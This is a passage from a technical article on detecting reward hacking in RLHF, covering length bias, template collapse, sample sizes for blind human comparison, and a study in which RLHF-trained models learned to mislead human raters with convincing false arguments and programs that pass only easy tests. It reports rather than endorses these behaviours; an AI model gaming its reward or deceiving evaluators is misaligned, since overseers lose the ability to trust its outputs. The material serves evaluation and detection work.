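| Reward 1 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Reward 2 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 |

If ratings don't vary within a group, both rewards have a correlation of 0.76 with human ratings and $A = 1.15$. But Reward 1 is good at identifying bad texts and poor at picking the best, so its $B$ is −0.5. Reward 2 has the opposite strengths and a $B$ of +0.5. At a KL distance of 0.10, the formula predicts a gain of 0.32 for Reward 1 and 0.42 for Reward 2. Choosing only from the top group would gain 0.5 with Reward 1 and 1.5 with Reward 2.

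The same problem appears when researchers train policies. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built ten reward models from data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the ground truth. A reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs correlated only moderately with the optimized policy's performance (Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.66 for best-of-N and 0.47 for PPO). Policies trained on equally accurate reward models could perform quite differently.

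Choi and colleagues tested PACE on existing ratings, including SummEval's and a set of professional translation ratings from the annual machine translation competitions. In most tests one rater's scores played the part of the learned reward, and the average of the other raters was the true quality. They estimated $A$ and $B$ on 30% of the texts, predicted the gain on the remaining 70%, and repeated this with 50 random splits. These are the average results at a KL distance of 0.10, in the units of each rating scale:

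| Ratings | Score optimized | Actual gain | Error with $A$ only | Error with $A$ and $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | One human rater | 0.215 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| SummEval | GPT-4o as judge | 0.068 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| Translation | One human rater | 0.852 | 0.130 | 0.085 |

When an open reward model provided the scores on SummEval, adding $B$ cut the error by 27%. Isotonic regression, which fits any non-decreasing curve to the calibration data, predicted the gains about as well, so PACE's main advantage is that its two coefficients are easy to interpret.

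These tests only reweight texts that already exist. When Choi and colleagues trained a small language model with DPO and measured quality with a separate reward model, quality improved by about half as much as ideal reweighting would have achieved at the same KL distance (0.021 against 0.042).

PACE doesn't predict the effects of strong optimization. Its formula keeps only the first two terms of a series, and the neglected terms grow with $d$. For Reward 1, the formula peaks at a gain of 0.67 at 1.33 nats, but the actual gain never exceeds 0.53, and even choosing only from the top group is just $\log 3$, or 1.10 nats, from the starting set. Choi and colleagues checked distances up to 0.10 nats, while best-of-2 already reaches 0.19 and OpenAI's good Reddit policies went much further. A trained policy can also write kinds of text that nobody rated. PACE can help a team decide whether a reward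 is worth optimizing gently, but it can't explain a fall in ROUGE late in training.

### Checks that a program can run

A moderate fall has a small likelihood ratio, so a team needs more evidence. It can multiply the likelihood ratios of several checks only if their errors are unrelated. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, for example, give nearly the same information. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort.

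*Length-matched scores* separate better writing from more writing. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the policy's reward with the starting model's inside each group. With $w_b$ for the share of answers in group $b$, the part of the reward gain that length doesn't explain is

$$\frac{\sum_b w_b\,\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{policy}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{start}}\big)}{\bar r^{\,\text{policy}} - \bar r^{\,\text{start}}}$$

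This share was 53% for technical questions, 27% for dialogues and only 2% for WebGPT, a set of general questions with long answers. On WebGPT, the average answer had grown from 100 tokens to 230, which left few answers of similar length to compare. A stronger KL penalty kept answers shorter, but the share was still only 15%.

A low share is a warning but doesn't prove exploitation, because longer answers can be more informative. Singhal and colleagues also trained policies with a reward based only on length. Language-model judges preferred these policies to the starting model almost as often as they preferred policies trained on a learned reward (56% against 58% on WebGPT). Any preference the judges had for length can't fully explain this, because picking the longest of eight samples gave even longer answers but won only 48% of the time.

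Other results suggest that much of the growth in length is avoidable. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO training doubled the length of an eight-billion-parameter model's answers from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A version that rescaled rewards by length raised the Arena-Hard score from 77.2 to 92.8 while keeping answers at 1,178 tokens. Controlling for length can also improve an evaluation. It raised AlpacaEval's agreement with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, according to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026).

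Length has to be monitored during training. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, states that testing reward models for length bias before training often failed to prevent it, so the developers watched for the bias throughout the run and recalibrated the reward model when it appeared.

A policy that passes this check may still be exploiting something else. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model with a penalty on length. Its answers became shorter but also more confident, and its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. They also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of stored answers can show whether such a correction removed a bias or only shifted the optimization pressure to another feature. Evaluators therefore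 have to examine what the optimized policy writes and track several features at once. ROUGE monitoring uses the policy's own outputs, but it tracks only one feature. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise compares addressing features one at a time to whack-a-mole.

*Comparing overlap with embedding similarity* tests whether rewording could explain the fall. A paraphrase should lower BERTScore much less than ROUGE, while text that has gone off topic lowers both. How much less depends on the dataset, and a team can measure it by paraphrasing a few hundred of the starting model's outputs and rescoring them. Suppose paraphrasing lowers ROUGE-L by 8 points and BERTScore by 1. If the policy's scores have dropped by 8 and 4, rewording probably doesn't explain the whole drop. If they have dropped by about as much as the paraphrases' scores, that rules out only the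 larger failures, because a wrong name barely changes either score.

*Diversity across prompts* exposes a policy that gives every prompt the same kind of answer, one the reward model scores highly. Improvement usually makes answers depend more on the prompt, while a template makes them depend on it less. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports models that converged on high-reward templates regardless of the input. Counting repeated outputs and shuffling the references, as for the universal translations, will detect this. A shared opening such as "Certainly!" may be harmless, so the count should cover whole answers as well as first words.

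A sentence-level scatter plot shows whether a fall in average ROUGE is spread across most outputs or concentrated in a few. The team plots each output's change in learned reward against its change in ROUGE. A change of style should lower ROUGE slightly for most outputs, whereas a partial breakdown leaves a few with scores near zero. Reading the ten outputs with the largest drops in ROUGE would show which has happened.

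Outputs whose reward rose most while ROUGE fell are the ones to read first. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* reports one run in which the rate of reward hacking reached 42.6%, and the rate was even higher among outputs whose reward had risen above the starting model's. But a good rewrite that is worded very differently from the reference can also raise reward and lower ROUGE. MINTADJUST, the correction for COMET, uses similar disagreements between scores and has the same problem.

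Once a reader suspects a particular trick, a program can test for it by removing the suspected feature and rescoring the output. If deleting "What should I do?" from the end of a summary sharply lowers the learned reward, much of the reward came from the question. The survey describes a framework called Evaluator Stress Tests that makes such controlled changes to a policy's outputs during training.

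### Checks that need the source or a reader

*Factual checks against the source* find errors that fluent wording hides. They distinguish exploitation from improvement well because persuasive wording doesn't make a false statement true, and because the source is separate from both the reward model and the reference. For a summary, a person or a specialized model checks each claim against the article. If there is no source text, the check requires questions with known answers.

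The format of the questions affects whether a reference metric detects damage. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed level while accuracy on open-ended questions fell, so a team that used only MMLU would have missed the damage. Detecting an increase in rare errors also takes large samples. For an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference when the error rate rises from 5% to 10%, a team has to check about 435 outputs from each model.

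*Blind human comparison* costs the most per output but comes closest to measuring what the learned reward is supposed to predict. Raters see two outputs in random order, without knowing which model wrote which. The number of comparisons needed to tell a true win rate $p$ from 50%, with a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power, is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

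For $p = 0.6$ the numerator is $0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39$. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives about 194.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |

These numbers include only comparisons with a winner. In Shu and colleagues' comparison of BLEURT-trained and original translations, 54% of the adequacy verdicts were ties. At that rate, getting 194 decisive verdicts would take about 420 sentences, but the study had only 50 per language direction. Its nearly even result therefore can't rule out a moderate improvement or a moderate decline.

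Noisy raters increase the number of comparisons needed. On summaries from OpenAI's optimized policy, labelers probably picked the better of two only about 73% of the time. If a new policy is truly better on 70% of prompts, such labelers will choose it only $0.7\times0.73 + 0.3\times0.27 = 59\%$ of the time. Detecting that takes about 230 comparisons, instead of the 47 needed with labelers who make no errors.

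This test should use a random sample of outputs. Outputs chosen because their scores diverge are good for finding exploits, but they can't show how common exploits are or whether the policy is better overall.

### When human approval is exploited

Blind comparison fails if the policy has learned to fool the raters as well as the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied two tasks with stored correct answers. On QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens, the model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and raters had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. On APPS, a set of programming problems, raters had ten minutes to test a program. The study compared results on 250 problems per dataset before and after RLHF. It used two reward models for QuALITY, one trained on general preferences from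 Chatbot Arena and one on judgments of the reading task.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| APPS | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier questions can't explain the change. The raters had not become careless either, since they spent slightly longer on the programming task and wrote slightly more tests after RLHF.

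After RLHF, a rater's approval was weaker evidence that an answer was correct. Even if raters accepted every correct answer, the likelihood ratio of an approval on QuALITY with the general reward could be at most $1/0.467 = 2.1$ before RLHF and $1/0.702 = 1.4$ after it. Adding more raters of the same kind would measure approval more precisely but would not correct this.

Reading the outputs would have helped less than usual, because the trained model's false arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Its wrong programs often passed every test the raters wrote. A detector based on the model's internal vectors did not help either. It was nearly perfect at finding flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but close to chance on this model's programs.

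The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a critique by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll in ICLR Blogposts, points out that the QuALITY reward models never saw the story. The policy saw a version cut so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. Neither could learn to favour correct answers, so persuasion was the main way left to raise the reward. When the critics supplied the full story, switched to a newer language model and made other fixes, accuracy with the general reward rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model.

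The original researchers defend their setup in a reply printed with *Is the evidence in language models learn to mislead humans*, the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They note that truncation is common in popular training software and that real raters can't check long documents in a few minutes. This fairly describes some training runs, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and didn't mention these limits. Its results are best read as showing that RLHF *can* teach a model to mislead people when the reward model can't check the answers.

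The critics also noticed that their reproduced models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Counting the letters across prompts would have revealed this, but raters judging one answer at a time could not have seen it.

The researchers could see the lack of progress because they used the stored answers to check correctness rather than to measure overlap. On QuALITY, they checked only whether the model chose the right option. An overlap score would hardly fall if an output copied a long stored explanation but ended in the wrong letter. On APPS, they ran each program on an average of 34 tests. A correct program may share little text with the stored solution if it uses a different method, and a copy with one changed symbol may fail every test.

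A model can also exploit a correctness check that is used in training. The reward on APPS was whether a program passed the two easiest tests, and the policy learned to pass simple tests without solving more problems. The full set of tests revealed this because it was not used in training. Wen and colleagues also trained models on the full correctness check. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often.

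Many tasks, such as summarization, have no single correct answer to store. A team can still check details such as dates and amounts, but a reader who knows the article has to judge whether the summary includes the right information.
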